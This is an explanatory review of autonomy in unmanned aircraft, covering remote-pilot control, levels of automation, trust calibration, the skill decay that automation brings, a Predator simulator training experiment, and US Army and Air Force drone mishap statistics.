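# Autonomy in unmanned aircraft: operator training, trust and the investigation of crashes

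## How unmanned aircraft are controlled, and what trust in them means

An unmanned aircraft flies with no pilot on board. A remote pilot, usually on the ground, flies or supervises it over a radio link. The aircraft, its control station, the link and the people who run them make up an unmanned aircraft system. Newspapers call these aircraft drones, a word that suits the small ones best. Hobbs, in *Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems*, calls them remotely piloted aircraft, following the International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency for air transport. They range from small drones that a person steers by hand to the Global Hawk, a large American surveillance aircraft that taxis, takes off, flies its route and lands under automatic control.

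As machines take over more of this work, remote pilots practise it less and find it harder to judge when to step in. Crashes also become harder to explain, because the cause may lie with the pilot, the software, the manufacturer or the organisation that runs the flights, and often lies with several of them at once.

### The control station and the radio link

*Human Factors of Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems* (Hobbs, Cardoza and Null, 2021) lists six things that make remote piloting hard for people: control and communication by radio, the loss of natural sensing, the physical characteristics of the control station, transfer of control in flight, reliance on automation, and flight termination. Flight termination means deliberately ending a flight, if necessary by bringing the aircraft down where it will do the least harm.

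A control station can be a hand-held box with two joysticks, a laptop, or a room full of screens. It sends commands to the aircraft and receives measurements such as speed, height and fuel, usually with a camera picture. When the aircraft is near the station, the signal travels directly between their antennas. Beyond the horizon, it normally goes through a satellite, and each stage, including video compression, adds delay.

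Delay in the control link matters because flying by hand is a loop of watching and correcting. The pilot sees a wing drop, moves the stick, sees the wing come up and eases off. Over a slow link, the picture is old when it arrives, the command takes time to reach the aircraft, and the pilot must wait again to see its effect. A pilot who keeps correcting until the picture looks right will have corrected too much. Over a satellite link, the loop can take a second or more, which is tolerable for sending an aircraft to a new height but bad for landing one in a gusty wind.

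Remote pilots also lose much of what a pilot on board senses without trying. Williams (2008), in *Documentation of Sensory Information in the Operation of Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), writes that they typically cannot hear the engine, feel turbulence, or feel the air loads through the controls, and get all their information from electronic displays. Williams thinks the number of senses matters as well as the amount of information, since people perceive a faint flickering light better when a sound accompanies it. His later simulator experiment gives this idea some support. In *An Investigation of Sensory Information, Levels of Automation, and Piloting Experience*, Williams (2012) found that sound in the control station improved pilots' responses to engine failures. Yet pilots who fly by camera image usually get no live sound, according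 to *Remotely Piloted Aircraft* (2019), a research summary from the University of New South Wales (UNSW).

Hobbs and Shively suggest in *Human Factor Challenges of Remotely Piloted Aircraft* that designers might have prevented some poor control-station interfaces by applying existing cockpit rules.

Lost link, the loss of the radio connection, has no counterpart in a manned cockpit. The aircraft then follows a plan that the crew loaded beforehand. It might climb, fly to a set point, circle there while the equipment tries to reconnect, and after a fixed time head for a landing site. The plan can become unsafe if it isn't updated, because a route that cleared every hill from the take-off point may run into one from wherever the aircraft is two hours later. Pankok, Bass and colleagues (2017), in *Considerations of Unmanned Aircraft System Procedures & Control Stations*, recommend requiring an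 autonomous mode to handle lost link, so even an aircraft that people mostly fly by hand needs some ability to fly alone. For other tasks, the experienced pilots and specialists they consulted saw no need for much more automation than manned aircraft have, provided that the station receives timely and accurate information. The delays and missing cues just described make that condition hard to meet.

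Transfer of control is the passing of command from one person or station to another. Most larger systems need it because long flights outlast a crew's shift and can go beyond a station's radio range. Williams (2006), in *Human Factors Implications of Unmanned Aircraft Accidents*, found problems with it in almost every system, commonly because the receiving crew did not know the current switch positions and settings. During a flight test in July 2004, one of the two pilot consoles of an Altair, a relative of the Predator B, malfunctioned, and the crew moved control to the other. The transfer took long enough for the aircraft to enter its lost-link mode. The engine stopped as the second console came online, which observers attributed to a fuel switch in the wrong position. The pilot restarted the engine using the restart checklist.

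Under the conditions Pankok and colleagues set for a handover, the aircraft flies straight and level above a minimum height and outside congested airspace, and the two stations stay in voice contact throughout. They also assume that the aircraft has no automatic check on the receiving station's settings, so procedures must ensure that those settings are correct. Williams had proposed a connection between the stations that makes the receiver's settings match the sender's before command passes.

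### By hand, through a console, and by autopilot

The simplest way to fly an unmanned aircraft is to stand within sight of it. The pilot, whom the military calls an external pilot, holds a radio-control box much like a hobbyist's, with joysticks that move the control surfaces directly. The pilot's eyesight limits how far away the aircraft can be flown. An object's apparent size is an angle θ, where tan θ = width ÷ distance, and good human vision resolves about one sixtieth of a degree. In theory, a person can therefore make out a one-foot object at 3,438 feet, about a kilometre. Williams's report on sensory information contrasts this with a rule from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, that an aircraft must fill twelve times that angle before anyone has a reasonable chance of seeing it. This reduces the distance to 286 feet, or 87 metres. A pilot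 who already knows where to look will see the aircraft from farther away, but can't tell which way it is banking when it is only a speck.

Another difficulty is that the controls reverse when the aircraft turns back toward the pilot. Moving the stick left sends the aircraft to the pilot's left as it flies away, but to the pilot's right as it returns. Williams's accident figures are consistent with this problem. For the Hunter, a US Army reconnaissance aircraft, 47% of the accidents with human-factors causes happened during landing, and another 20% involved an external pilot's error at take-off. For the Pioneer, which also needs an external pilot, the landing share was 68%. These figures show when the accidents happened but not the risk per landing, because they don't include the number of flights. In 2004, the engineers Quigley, Goodrich and Beard tried other controls. A hand-held model of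 the aircraft, which the pilot tilted to steer, gave the fastest response but didn't remove the reversal. Spoken commands such as "go north" removed it but were less reliable.

Moving the pilot to a console with a forward camera view removes the reversal, but the pilot must then cope with the delay, a narrow field of view and the missing cues. Pilots can hand-fly the Predator, an American military aircraft, this way. Systems differ in what the stick commands, and Williams (2007), in *An Assessment of Pilot Control Interfaces for Unmanned Aircraft*, explains why the difference matters. A conventional control yoke sets roll acceleration, which builds up into a roll rate and then an angle of bank. Bank produces a rate of turn, which builds up into a new heading, and holding that heading for long enough brings the aircraft to a new position. Most of these steps are integrations over time, and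 a pilot who controls roll acceleration does all of them by eye and judgement. If the stick commands bank angle instead, a computer handles the first steps. If the pilot marks a waypoint, which is a position on a map for the aircraft to fly to, the computer handles all of them.

The higher-level commands make flying easier but limit what the pilot can do. A pilot who enters an altitude does not have to watch the climb but cannot choose how fast to climb. In June 2003 the Helios, a solar-powered aircraft designed for very long flights at high altitude, broke up in turbulence. Its control panel offered only autopilot-type inputs. According to the accident report, which Williams quotes, the panel gave the pilot no direct control of the aircraft's attitude and no way to recognise that it was about to depart from controlled flight.

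Flying by waypoints is the usual form of supervisory control, in which a person sets goals and watches while the machine does the moment-to-moment flying. All 15 systems in Williams's inventory, which came from nine manufacturers, allowed it, and only three still included flying by direct sight. Supervising a machine can be demanding. Williams cites a comparison of airline crews who had to change their flight plan in the air, in either the older DC-9 or the more automated MD-88. All of them finished safely, but the MD-88 crews took longer, reported a higher workload and talked twice as much during the change. Their captains typically asked questions rather than giving orders as the DC-9 captains did. The MD-88 crews also had more ways of making the change, some of them complicated to enter.

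### Levels of autonomy

The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of a design standard, defines automation as a device or system independently doing what a person used to do. Engineers also wanted to distinguish degrees of automation. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank developed the best-known scale at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1978, for undersea vehicles. Its ten levels, in plain words, are as follows.

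| Level | How the person and the computer share a decision |
|---|---|
| 1 | The person decides and acts without help |
| 2 | The computer sets out all the options |
| 3 | The computer narrows them to a few |
| 4 | The computer recommends one |
| 5 | The computer carries out its recommendation if the person approves |
| 6 | The computer allows a limited time for a veto, then acts |
| 7 | The computer acts and always informs the person afterwards |
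| 8 | The computer acts and informs the person only on request |
| 9 | The computer acts and itself determines whether to inform the person |
| 10 | The computer decides and acts without regard to the person |

At level 5, called management by consent, the machine acts only if the person agrees. Level 6 is management by exception, where the machine acts unless the person objects in time. If a remote pilot is busy with something else and does not respond, the machine will therefore wait at level 5 but go ahead at level 6.

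A single scale of this kind does not show who gathered the information behind the decision or who interpreted it. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) split the work into four functions and rated each from low to high. They wanted an objective basis for deciding what to automate and how far, because they thought automation changes what people do rather than merely replacing it. The model can be applied, for example, to an automatic landing by a typical fixed-wing aircraft whose remote pilot can order it to go round again.

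| Function | The machine's part | The remote pilot's part | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Measures position, height and speed by satellite navigation, radar or laser | Watches the displays and perhaps a camera picture | High |
| Analysing it | Compares the measurements with the planned approach and works out whether the wheels are on the ground | Sees the result, with little means of checking it | High |
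| Deciding | Continues or breaks off according to fixed limits | Can order a go-around while there is time | Fairly high, about level 6 |
| Acting | Moves the control surfaces, throttle and brakes | Nothing, unless the system allows a manual takeover | Very high |

The rating for deciding depends on how much time is left before touchdown. A minute before, the pilot can object and the aircraft will climb away. In the last second, the link delay may be longer than the time left, in which case the pilot's veto can't take effect. The first two rows matter just as much after a crash, because an error in measuring height can pass through analysis and decision into action without anyone being able to notice it.

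A single number for a whole aircraft is also misleading because its level of autonomy can change during a flight. In the systems that Williams surveyed, pilots who had direct control of the surfaces used it only for take-off and landing, and used a more automatic form of control en route. The same aircraft can be at level 1 on the runway and under supervisory control an hour later. If the link fails, it flies for a while with nobody able to intervene. An investigator therefore learns very little from the label "semi-autonomous" and needs to know which functions the machine was performing, and in which mode, when things went wrong.

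A high level of autonomy does not imply machine learning either. Most of the unmanned aircraft in the well-documented crashes since 2000 ran conventional software, in which the computer applied rules that engineers had written in advance, such as the limits for abandoning a landing. Such rules can still surprise people because engineers cannot foresee every situation. Williams reviewed several early accidents and concluded that the automation had "performed as designed but not as anticipated".

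### Trust and reliance

A remote pilot who cannot check every step of the machine's work has to trust some of it. In their 2004 review *Trust in automation*, Lee and See define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an ..." under uncertainty and vulnerability. The agent can be a person or a machine. Uncertainty and vulnerability are part of the definition because a pilot who knew the outcome in advance, or had nothing to lose by it, would not need trust.

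Reliance is what the pilot does, such as accepting the machine's advice or leaving it in control. Lee and See link trust to reliance through a chain in which beliefs about the machine shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention becomes an action if circumstances allow. Often they don't. A pilot who trusts the autopilot may fly by hand because there is no time to set it up, and one who distrusts it may leave it on because other tasks need attention. A questionnaire about trust is therefore poor evidence of what a pilot did, as is a flight log of what the pilot felt. Not all writers use the terms this way. Israelsen (2017), in *I can assure you [...] that it's going to be all right*, a survey with unmanned vehicles in mind, describes trust in its main example as a willingness to rely on the vehicle, which is an intention in Lee and See's chain.

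Lee and See name three bases for trust. Performance is what the machine does now and has done in the past, such as a landing system's record of two hundred safe landings. Process is how it works, for instance how the landing system measures height and what makes it break off an approach. Purpose is what its designers built it for, and whether the present use falls within that. Trust that rests on only one basis tends to be fragile. A pilot who knows only about the two hundred safe landings cannot tell whether that record applies to a landing in fog at an unfamiliar airfield.

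Trust is calibrated when it matches what the machine can do in a given situation. Suppose an automatic landing system succeeds 99 times in 100 in calm air and 80 times in 100 in a strong crosswind. A pilot who expects 95 successes in both conditions trusts it slightly too little in calm air and far too much in the crosswind. Lee and See call this poor resolution, meaning that large changes in capability produce only small changes in trust. They also want trust to be specific to the function and the moment, so that a pilot might rightly trust an aircraft to hold its height but not to land on a wet runway.

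To decide whether to take over, a pilot with well-calibrated trust in the automation must also judge their own ability. If the automation lands successfully 80 times in 100 in a given crosswind and the pilot would succeed 70 times, the automation is still the better choice. A pilot who seldom lands by hand has little evidence for estimating their own success rate.

Designers can try to match users' trust to how trustworthy the machine is through what the machine shows them. Israelsen uses the term "assurance" for any property or behaviour of the machine that raises or lowers a user's trust. Examples would include an estimate of a plan's chance of success and a message that the mission is not going as expected. An assurance directly affects only the user's attitude, and the user may still act in a way that doesn't reflect it.

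### Over-reliance, under-use and the out-of-the-loop problem

People can rely on machines too much, which researchers often call misuse, or too little, which they call disuse. Lee and See give an example of each from outside aviation. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, workers rejected automatic controllers and lost much of the benefit.

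Over-reliance takes two overlapping forms. Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's advice over contrary evidence, or to treat the absence of an alarm as proof that nothing is wrong. For example, a remote pilot may accept the displayed height even when the camera picture clearly shows it is wrong. Complacency means paying less attention, as when a pilot stops checking the display against other information because it has been right for months.

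Operating companies may not be able to prevent over-reliance on automation by hiring sceptics. In an experiment that Lee and See discuss, Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1993) measured people's general readiness to trust automation on a complacency scale and then had them watch for failures in a system of constant reliability. People with high scores detected 53.4% of the failures, compared with 18.7% for people with low scores. Lee and See tentatively suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what the machine can do. A single experiment is weak evidence, but it counts against treating a trusting disposition and over-reliance as the same thing.

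Williams describes the out-of-the-loop problem as the finding that people who work with automation become less able to detect its errors and take over manually. This happens even when they intend to watch carefully. They lose time noticing that something is wrong, and more time working out the aircraft's position, speed and mode. A remote pilot is at a greater disadvantage than an airline pilot because they can't feel the aircraft lurch or hear the engine change, the link delays their first correction, and they may be out of practice at flying manually.

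Williams saw two possible remedies: keeping the pilot better informed of what the aircraft is about to do and able to step in, or making the automation flexible enough to handle unforeseen events. The first helps only if the pilot can still fly the aircraft, and the second would leave the pilot with even less flying to do.

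## Training remote pilots when the aircraft does most of the flying

Engineers encountered the problem of lost practice in factories and power stations before unmanned aircraft were common. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described it in people who supervise industrial plants, with a few examples from the flight deck. She argued that designers may regard the person as unreliable and try to replace them with automation. The person is then left with the tasks the designers could not automate, whether or not those tasks make a sensible job. These are usually watching the machine and taking over when it goes wrong.

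### What Bainbridge's argument predicts

Taking over from automation requires skill with the controls. An experienced plant operator can bring a process to a new level with a few adjustments, knowing how large to make each one and when, whereas a beginner overshoots and swings back and forth around the target. Bainbridge thought this knowledge was especially likely to fade without use, so somebody who has spent months watching an automated plant may handle it like a beginner. If the plant then responds strangely, they can't easily tell whether it has a fault or they have misjudged the control. A takeover also tends to happen when something has already gone wrong, so it needs more skill than ordinary work.

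Knowledge also fades, and people recall most quickly what they use often. They learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result, so they don't retain classroom teaching without practice. Bainbridge reported a worry that the first people to supervise automated plants were relying on skills they had learned by hand, which their successors would never acquire. She knew of one plant where operators switched to manual control on the night shift unless managers were there to stop them.

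A recent crash of a manned aircraft shows what a late takeover from automation can look like. The U.S. Army Combat Readiness Center published its *FY24 Aviation Annual Assessment* (2025) with a review of the loss of an MC-12V, a small twin-engined aeroplane, on a steep night approach with no visible horizon. At 1,500 feet the aircraft began descending at about 3,000 feet a minute, which left the crew about thirty seconds to react. They switched the automatic vertical navigation off and on several times to restore the mode they wanted. One pilot then saw the runway lights rising in the windscreen, took the controls and pulled up too late. The two pilots had 391 and 620 total flying hours. The review warns against over-reliance on automation, but it cannot show that more practice at flying by hand would have saved the aircraft.

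Bainbridge's argument leads to three testable predictions about remote pilots. Pilots who train with automatic help should perform worse without it than their training scores suggest. Skill should depend on recent practice, so a qualification earned two years ago is poor evidence of what a pilot can do today. Pilots should also need more training as they intervene less often, because the job no longer gives them the practice. This last prediction contradicts the common hope that more automated aircraft will require less training.

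Bainbridge suggested letting people control the process by hand for a short time in every shift, or giving them simulator practice where that is impractical. A crude simulator can teach how a process generally behaves, but people need a realistic one to learn fast and accurate reactions. No simulator can include a fault that nobody has thought of, so she wanted training to cover general strategies for solving problems as well as fixed responses. She thought failures that develop within a few seconds need a reliable automatic response.

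Some unmanned aircraft have no manual controls, so their operators cannot practice flying them by hand and do not need stick-and-rudder skill. They still need knowledge, because somebody must load the right plan, notice when a plan is wrong and decide what to do about it.

### A training experiment on a Predator simulator

Blitch (2012) tested the first prediction in a master's thesis at Colorado State University, *Implications for Automation Assistance in Unmanned Aerial System Operator Training*. The thesis followed an experiment by Clegg, Heggestad and Blalock in which novices learned to run a simulated orange-juice pasteuriser. Automatic help gave the novices an early advantage that disappeared with practice. Those who had been required to use the help performed worse when the experimenters took it away, even when they did so gradually. Blitch wanted to know whether the same would happen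 with an aircraft, where the student must also learn to move the controls well.

Twenty undergraduates took part, and a questionnaire confirmed that all were novices. Half trained entirely by hand, and the other half had an autopilot's help in the second of four sessions. The students used a Predator simulator developed by the Air Force Research Laboratory, with a joystick, a throttle and two screens. The simulator controlled the rudder for both groups. Each session lasted about an hour, on consecutive days where possible.

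| Session | Task | Attempts | Automatic help for the assisted group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Slow from 67 to 62 knots while holding height and heading | 20, of one minute each | None |
| 2 | Turn through 180 degrees while holding height and speed | 20, of one minute each | Autopilot controls pitch and throttle; the student controls only bank |
| 3 | Descend in a straight line while slowing down | 20, of one minute each | None |
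| 4 (test) | Make two descending turns and land | 5, of three to four minutes each | None |

The experimenters gave no coaching, but the simulator displayed a score after every attempt. Each score was a root-mean-square error, the square root of the average squared deviation from the ideal path, which gives large deviations more weight. An aircraft that stays 30 feet too high scores 30. One that is at the right height half the time and 60 feet too high the other half scores about 42, although its average deviation is also 30 feet. The landing test had one score for height along the descent path, known as the glide slope, and two for sideways position, one on the approach and one on the final leg. The simulator also recorded whether each attempt met a pass standard.

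Over the five landings, glide slope error averaged 186 for the assisted group and 124 for the manual group. The difference was about one standard deviation, and one that large would occur by chance less than one time in twenty if the groups were equal. The assisted group's sideways errors were also larger, at 123 against 103 on the approach and 100 against 85 on the final leg, but those differences could easily be due to chance. No student in either group met the pass standard for landing.

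Blitch points out that, as one would expect, the assisted students later had trouble with height, which the autopilot had controlled for them, along with speed, by working the pitch and throttle. They had steered for themselves throughout and turned about as accurately as the others. He attributes the difference to the way the help split the task into parts. Students in the manual group had to balance bank, pitch and throttle during the turn and learned how each affects the others, while the assisted students first had to handle all three together when they tried to land.

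Two problems weaken this result. First, the manual group was already doing better before anyone had help. In the first session its members passed an average of 5.7 attempts out of 20, against 1.3 for the assisted group, and they also held height and speed more closely. None of these differences was statistically significant, though at least one came close, and with only ten people in each group such a test can miss a real difference in ability. Blitch concluded from the tests that the groups started level and did not adjust the landing scores for the differences. Second, he ran separate tests on three landing measures. If the measures were independent and the help had no effect, at least one would still look significant about 14% of the time.

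The results for the third session, when the assisted group first flew without help, also appear to contain an error. The group averages for height, speed and passes repeat those of the first session. They can't be right, because they imply an average of 3.5 passes per student across both groups, while Blitch gives a combined average of 6.45 for that session. A separate analysis of the individual attempts has its own figures and finds no difference between the groups. If that analysis is sound, the harm from the help did not show up until students had to combine everything in a landing, and an instructor who looked only at the training scores would have missed it.

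The gap in glide-slope error shrank from 88 on the first landing to 21 on the fifth. Neither gap was significant on its own, and Blitch could not establish that the assisted group was catching up. He did not retest anyone weeks later, so the experiment does not show how fast people lose the skill once they have acquired it.

Blitch therefore found no measurable benefit from the autopilot's help in training once students flew without it. Whether the help did harm is less certain, because the evidence comes from one measure in a small experiment with unequal groups. The autopilot also held height and speed so poorly that no assisted student could pass an attempt in the second session, and the experimenters told those students to ignore two of their three scores. A better autopilot, or one that handed back one control at a time, might have given a different result, although the results of gradual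 withdrawal in the pasteuriser experiment are not encouraging.

### Pilots in the Air Force, enlisted operators in the Army

The US Air Force and the US Army disagreed for years about how much flying skill a remote pilot needs. In the 2000s the Air Force assigned trained pilots to its large unmanned aircraft, such as the Predator and the Global Hawk. The Army used enlisted soldiers, called operators, who were generally not pilots, and it relied more on automatic launch and landing. By 2009 the Air Force had begun to accept people without a pilot's rating for Predator training.

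In 2009 John Young, the Pentagon's outgoing head of acquisition, said that Air Force policy had caused unnecessary and expensive crashes. He said the Air Force had deliberately left automatic landing out of the Predator, while the Army did better with automatic landing and cheaply trained operators. The Register (2009) reported his criticism but warned that news outlets gave different versions of his figures and that his staff had issued corrections, so the figures are of little use for comparing the services.

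Even correct totals would have compared different kinds of flying. Route Fifty's *Control systems cited in unmanned aerial vehicle crashes* (2009) describes Predator operations at Kandahar in Afghanistan. A local crew launched each aircraft over a direct radio link, pilots at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada flew the mission by satellite, and the local crew took the aircraft back for landing. Strong crosswinds made landing difficult, and crews had no better-aligned runway nearby. In a staff-college paper arguing that officers should keep flying the Air Force's drones, Rafnson calls the service's missions riskier and more complicated than the Army's. If he is right, the Air Force could lose more aircraft per flight hour than the Army even if its pilots were equally good.

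The arrangement at Kandahar also meant that local crews launched and landed aircraft day after day, while pilots in Nevada could fly for months without landing one. Two pilots with the same licence and flying hours could have very different recent experience, so a policy on who may fly is only part of making sure pilots are prepared. At Nogales, Arizona, in 2006, a pilot new to the Predator B crashed while flying without the instructor who should have been with him.

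The services' accident rates are also hard to compare because the American armed forces classify accidents, which they call mishaps, by cost and injury, with Class A the most serious. C4ISRNET's *These two drones are leaders in accident rates* (2018) explains that the Shadow, a small Army reconnaissance aircraft, is so cheap that destroying one does not reach the Class A threshold, which the article gives as a million dollars. It reports 271 Shadow mishaps, only one of them in Class A, a collision with a C-130 transport over Afghanistan. Comparing Class A rates would therefore make the Shadow look remarkably safe. The Army's Gray Eagle is a closer match for the Predator because it is a larger relative, but the two flew different missions and were busiest in different years. The available rates for these aircraft do not isolate the effect of crew training.

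The errors made in accidents offer a somewhat better comparison. An Air Force study completed in March 2005, which Aviation Today summarised, reviewed 221 mishaps in the four services between 1994 and 2003 and found human factors in 133 of them. Experienced military pilots made as many judgement errors as enlisted operators with no flying background. The services did not differ in how often poor crew teamwork contributed. Skill-based errors, meaning mistakes in actions people carry out without much thought, made up a larger share in the Air Force, and most of these were errors of procedure.

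Landing a Predator by hand gives a pilot many more chances to make a skill error than supervising an automatic landing does, and the study compared shares of mishaps rather than errors per flight, so its results don't show that pilot training makes people clumsier. But the finding on judgement counts against a main argument for using experienced pilots, that flying teaches airmanship that transfers to any aircraft. The study also cites laboratory research in which 150 to 200 flight hours were enough for most pilots to learn basic Predator manoeuvres and landings. More experienced pilots did not do significantly better on these tasks, and some may have had habits to unlearn, such as relying on their sense of balance and peripheral vision when landing.

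Later Predator accidents also suggest that a pilot's rating was not enough. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the research psychologist Robert Nullmeyer told a symposium that equipment had been the main factor from 1997 to 2006, but that human error caused 83% of more recent mishaps. The problems included gaps in skill and knowledge, fixation on one thing, and poor crew coordination. The share caused by human error can rise because equipment fails less often, so the 83% alone does not show that pilots had become worse. The same magazine's *Remotely Piloted Aircraft, Safer Every Day* reports that Predator flying hours roughly tripled between fiscal 2007 and 2011, to 239,000, and that an Air Force safety engineer attributed improving accident rates to equipment redesign.

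### The Army's Shadow fleet

Comparing one fleet with itself over time removes some of these difficulties. Koch (2021) gives figures for the Shadow in *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Safety*, an article from the Army's Combat Readiness Center. Flying hours fell from 77,286 in fiscal 2017 to about 30,700 in fiscal 2021. Over the same five years, the rate of Class B and C mishaps, which for a Shadow can include the loss of the aircraft, nearly doubled. The Army attributed 40% of Shadow mishaps in fiscal 2019–2021 to human error, compared with 17% in the three years before.

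If the overall mishap rate per flight hour had been the same in both three-year periods, the rise in human error's share from 17% to 40% would mean that human-error mishaps became about 2.4 times as frequent, while all others fell by 28%. If the overall rate had doubled, human-error mishaps would have become 4.7 times as frequent and the others would have risen by 45%. The true figures probably lie somewhere between, because the near-doubling that Koch reports covers five years rather than two three-year averages. In either case, better equipment cannot by itself explain the larger share of human error. Mishaps that the Army attributed to human error became at least twice as common per hour flown, provided that its investigators applied the label in the same way throughout.

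This pattern fits Bainbridge's prediction about recent practice, but data from a longer period complicate it. C4ISRNET published hours and mishap counts for several earlier years, and the Combat Readiness Center published them for fiscal 2024.

| Year | Shadow flight hours | Mishaps | Mishaps per 100,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 126,874 | 69 | 54 |
| 2014 | 55,537 | 42 | 76 |
| 2015 | 44,242 | 16 | 36 |
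| 2016 | 68,778 | 30 | 44 |
| 2017 | 77,015 | 29 | 38 |
| Fiscal 2024 | 10,541 | 13 | 123 |

The rate in the last row counts only Class B and C mishaps in flight, so it isn't strictly comparable with the others, and it is based on 13 events. Even so, it is far above the rates for 2015 to 2017, and the fleet was flying about a seventh of its 2017 hours. The earlier rows don't show higher rates in years with fewer flight hours. Of the years C4ISRNET reported, the Shadow flew least in 2015 and had its lowest rate that year. In 2011 it flew nearly three times as much and had a higher rate, with more of its mishaps in Afghanistan than anywhere else.

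Total hours are also a poor measure of practice. If a unit halves both its flying hours and its number of pilots, each pilot gets as much practice as before. To test for skill decay, the Army would need to know how many hours each operator had flown, how recently, and how many launches and landings those hours included. It has done part of this analysis for its manned crews. The U.S. Army Combat Readiness Center found that the average flight experience of active-duty aviators fell by about 300 hours between 2013 and 2023. It called the loss a hazard but noted that investigators had not cited experience in every mishap.

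Several other factors could explain part of the Shadow's record. Shorter flights would raise the mishap rate per hour even if crews' skill had not changed, because they involve more launches and landings per hour in the air. A fleet that moves from war patrols to training at home may well fly shorter sorties. Materiel failures, the Army's term for equipment breakdowns, still caused most of its unmanned mishaps in Koch's account. The Shadow reports that C4ISRNET reviewed include 12 clear engine failures, as well as fuel and generator faults. The Army was also replacing older Shadows with a version that had a different engine, a longer wing and a digital data link. New equipment can reduce breakdowns but also lead to crew errors, because it brings new procedures.

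Koch blames supervision and standards. He asks commanders to make spot checks, enforce the use of checklists and take a direct part in training. Hardly any of his examples of human error across the Army's unmanned fleet involve bad steering. One crew had not loaded the terrain data into the control station, and the aircraft flew into the ground. Another ignored an ice warning and took off without de-icing. A third entered the wrong lost-link settings and failed to point an antenna at the ground terminal, and the aircraft ran out of fuel. A fourth launched in the wrong flight mode, with the control surfaces set to push the nose down.

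If these examples are typical, automation has moved much of the human error from the landing to the preparation. A pilot who sets up a hand-flown aircraft badly may still feel it behave oddly and correct it, but a crew that gives an automatic aircraft the wrong plan may not find out until the aircraft has carried it out. Practice still matters here because people forget procedures they seldom use, and Bainbridge's account of knowledge fits this work better than her account of manual skill. Supervision matters too. Koch's figures don't show whether a crew had forgotten a step, never learned it, or skipped it because nobody was checking.

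The Gray Eagle's record gives only limited support to the idea that falling flight hours cause human error. Human error's share of its mishaps averaged 41% over the five years to 2021. Its hours rose for most of that time and then dropped by 30%, and according to Koch neither the mishap rate nor the human-error share fell with them. Earlier, its mishap rate had climbed while it was flying more, from about 4 per 100,000 hours in 2011 (2 mishaps in about 54,700 hours) to about 20 in 2016 (15 mishaps, or one every 5,108 hours). At least 11 of its 35 Class A mishaps between 2011 and 2017 appear to have involved the engine, and seven involved lost links.

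Recent accident rates fluctuate widely because they are based on so few accidents. The Gray Eagle had one Class A accident in 64,516 flight hours in fiscal 2024, a rate of 1.55 per 100,000 hours. Another in the first weeks of fiscal 2025 put that year's rate at 10.19, because the fleet had flown fewer than 10,000 hours by then. A commander could learn almost nothing about a new training programme from either rate.

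### Does autonomy shorten training?

In August 2025 Major General Clair Gill, who commanded the Army's aviation school, said that operating an unmanned aircraft no longer required "exquisite piloting", according to the U.S. Army's *Army UAS and Launched Effects Summit Concludes at Fort Rucker*. He has a point about steering, since someone who will never fly by hand gains little from learning to do it well. If most pilots need 150 to 200 hours to learn to manoeuvre and land a Predator by hand, an aircraft that lands itself can eliminate some of those hours.

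The whole course may not get shorter, however. In *Media Roundtable with Col. Nicholas Ryan*, about the U.S. Army's Best Drone Warfighter competition, a speaker attributed the differences between teams to their skill in using the equipment rather than to the equipment itself. This need not contradict Gill, since a soldier who needs little steering skill can still need a good deal of practice at searching an area or choosing a route. Neither officer gave training times or accident figures, so their remarks are only the opinions of experienced people.

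Time saved on steering may also go to other duties. Soldier Systems Daily reports that the Army has been merging the jobs of Shadow operator and maintainer into a single specialty, 15X, so the same soldier will learn to fly and maintain the aircraft. Less piloting does not necessarily mean fewer people. An Army aviation general told Breaking Defense that the Army's "unmanned" formations were larger than its manned ones, at a time when experienced pilots and ground crew were leaving.

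Navy researchers expect training content to change as aircraft become more autonomous. *Considerations for Adapting Training Technologies for Manned-Unmanned Teaming Operations* (Anania, Atkinson and colleagues, 2020) examines crews who work alongside unmanned aircraft and singles out communication, trust and workload. Crew members have to learn where the machine displays what it will do next, when to question its recommendations, and which tasks to hand over to it when they are busy. They must also be able to trace a fault in a system that may be making its own decisions. Anania and colleagues add that crews may need continuing training as the machine's abilities grow, because what they learned about an earlier version can become wrong.

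The paper draws on earlier research and does not compare course lengths, so it can't show that training will take longer. It does suggest where a short course might go wrong. One recommendation it quotes from the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, is for training that explicitly builds trust in autonomous systems. But training for calibrated trust would sometimes have to lower trust. It would also have to teach pilots when an override is safe to use, which later sections discuss in relation to the British Watchkeeper.

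Published comparisons of training time are hard to find for the newest kinds of highly automated aircraft, and the likely savings differ between them. A fighter pilot who supervises an unmanned combat aircraft must learn to direct it as well as fly their own, which lengthens their training even if the second aircraft needs little steering. Automatic terminal guidance steers a small drone over the last stretch to its target, which is hard to fly by hand over a poor radio link. This could plausibly shorten training, at least for operators who would otherwise have to learn to fly that stretch themselves. They must still get the drone close to the target and recognise when it has locked on to the wrong thing.

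Delivery fleets come closest to the situation Bainbridge described. Suppose one flight in 1,000 needs a person to step in and each supervisor watches over 50 flights a day. Each supervisor would then intervene about once every 20 working days. If the problems are of ten equally common kinds, a supervisor would see each kind about once every 200 working days, or roughly once a year. If the aircraft were ten times as reliable, that would fall to about once a decade. Nearly all of the supervisor's practice would then have to come from a simulator, and the company would have to pay for that training even though the supervisor would rarely use it on the job.

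A useful trial would have to measure how well people handle faults as well as how long they take to complete a routine flight, because automation will almost always shorten that time. It could train one group on the automatic system alone and give another extra practice in handling failures and, where the aircraft allows it, in manual control. Both groups would then face faults they had not seen before, once at the end of the course and again after several months of ordinary supervision. If the group without the extra practice did as well both times, the shorter course would be a real saving.

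## Simulator and flight experiments on autonomy and trust

A supervisor who knows how to handle every fault must still notice when something is wrong, and how closely they monitor the machine depends partly on how much they trust it. Researchers study this by giving people a simulated mission and an imperfect automatic aid. They vary how much the aid decides, how often it is wrong or how much explanation it gives, then record what people say about it and what they do. The results don't always fit the theory of calibrated trust. Some experiments with unmanned aircraft found almost no difference in stated trust between conditions where the theory would predict one.

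### How much the machine decides

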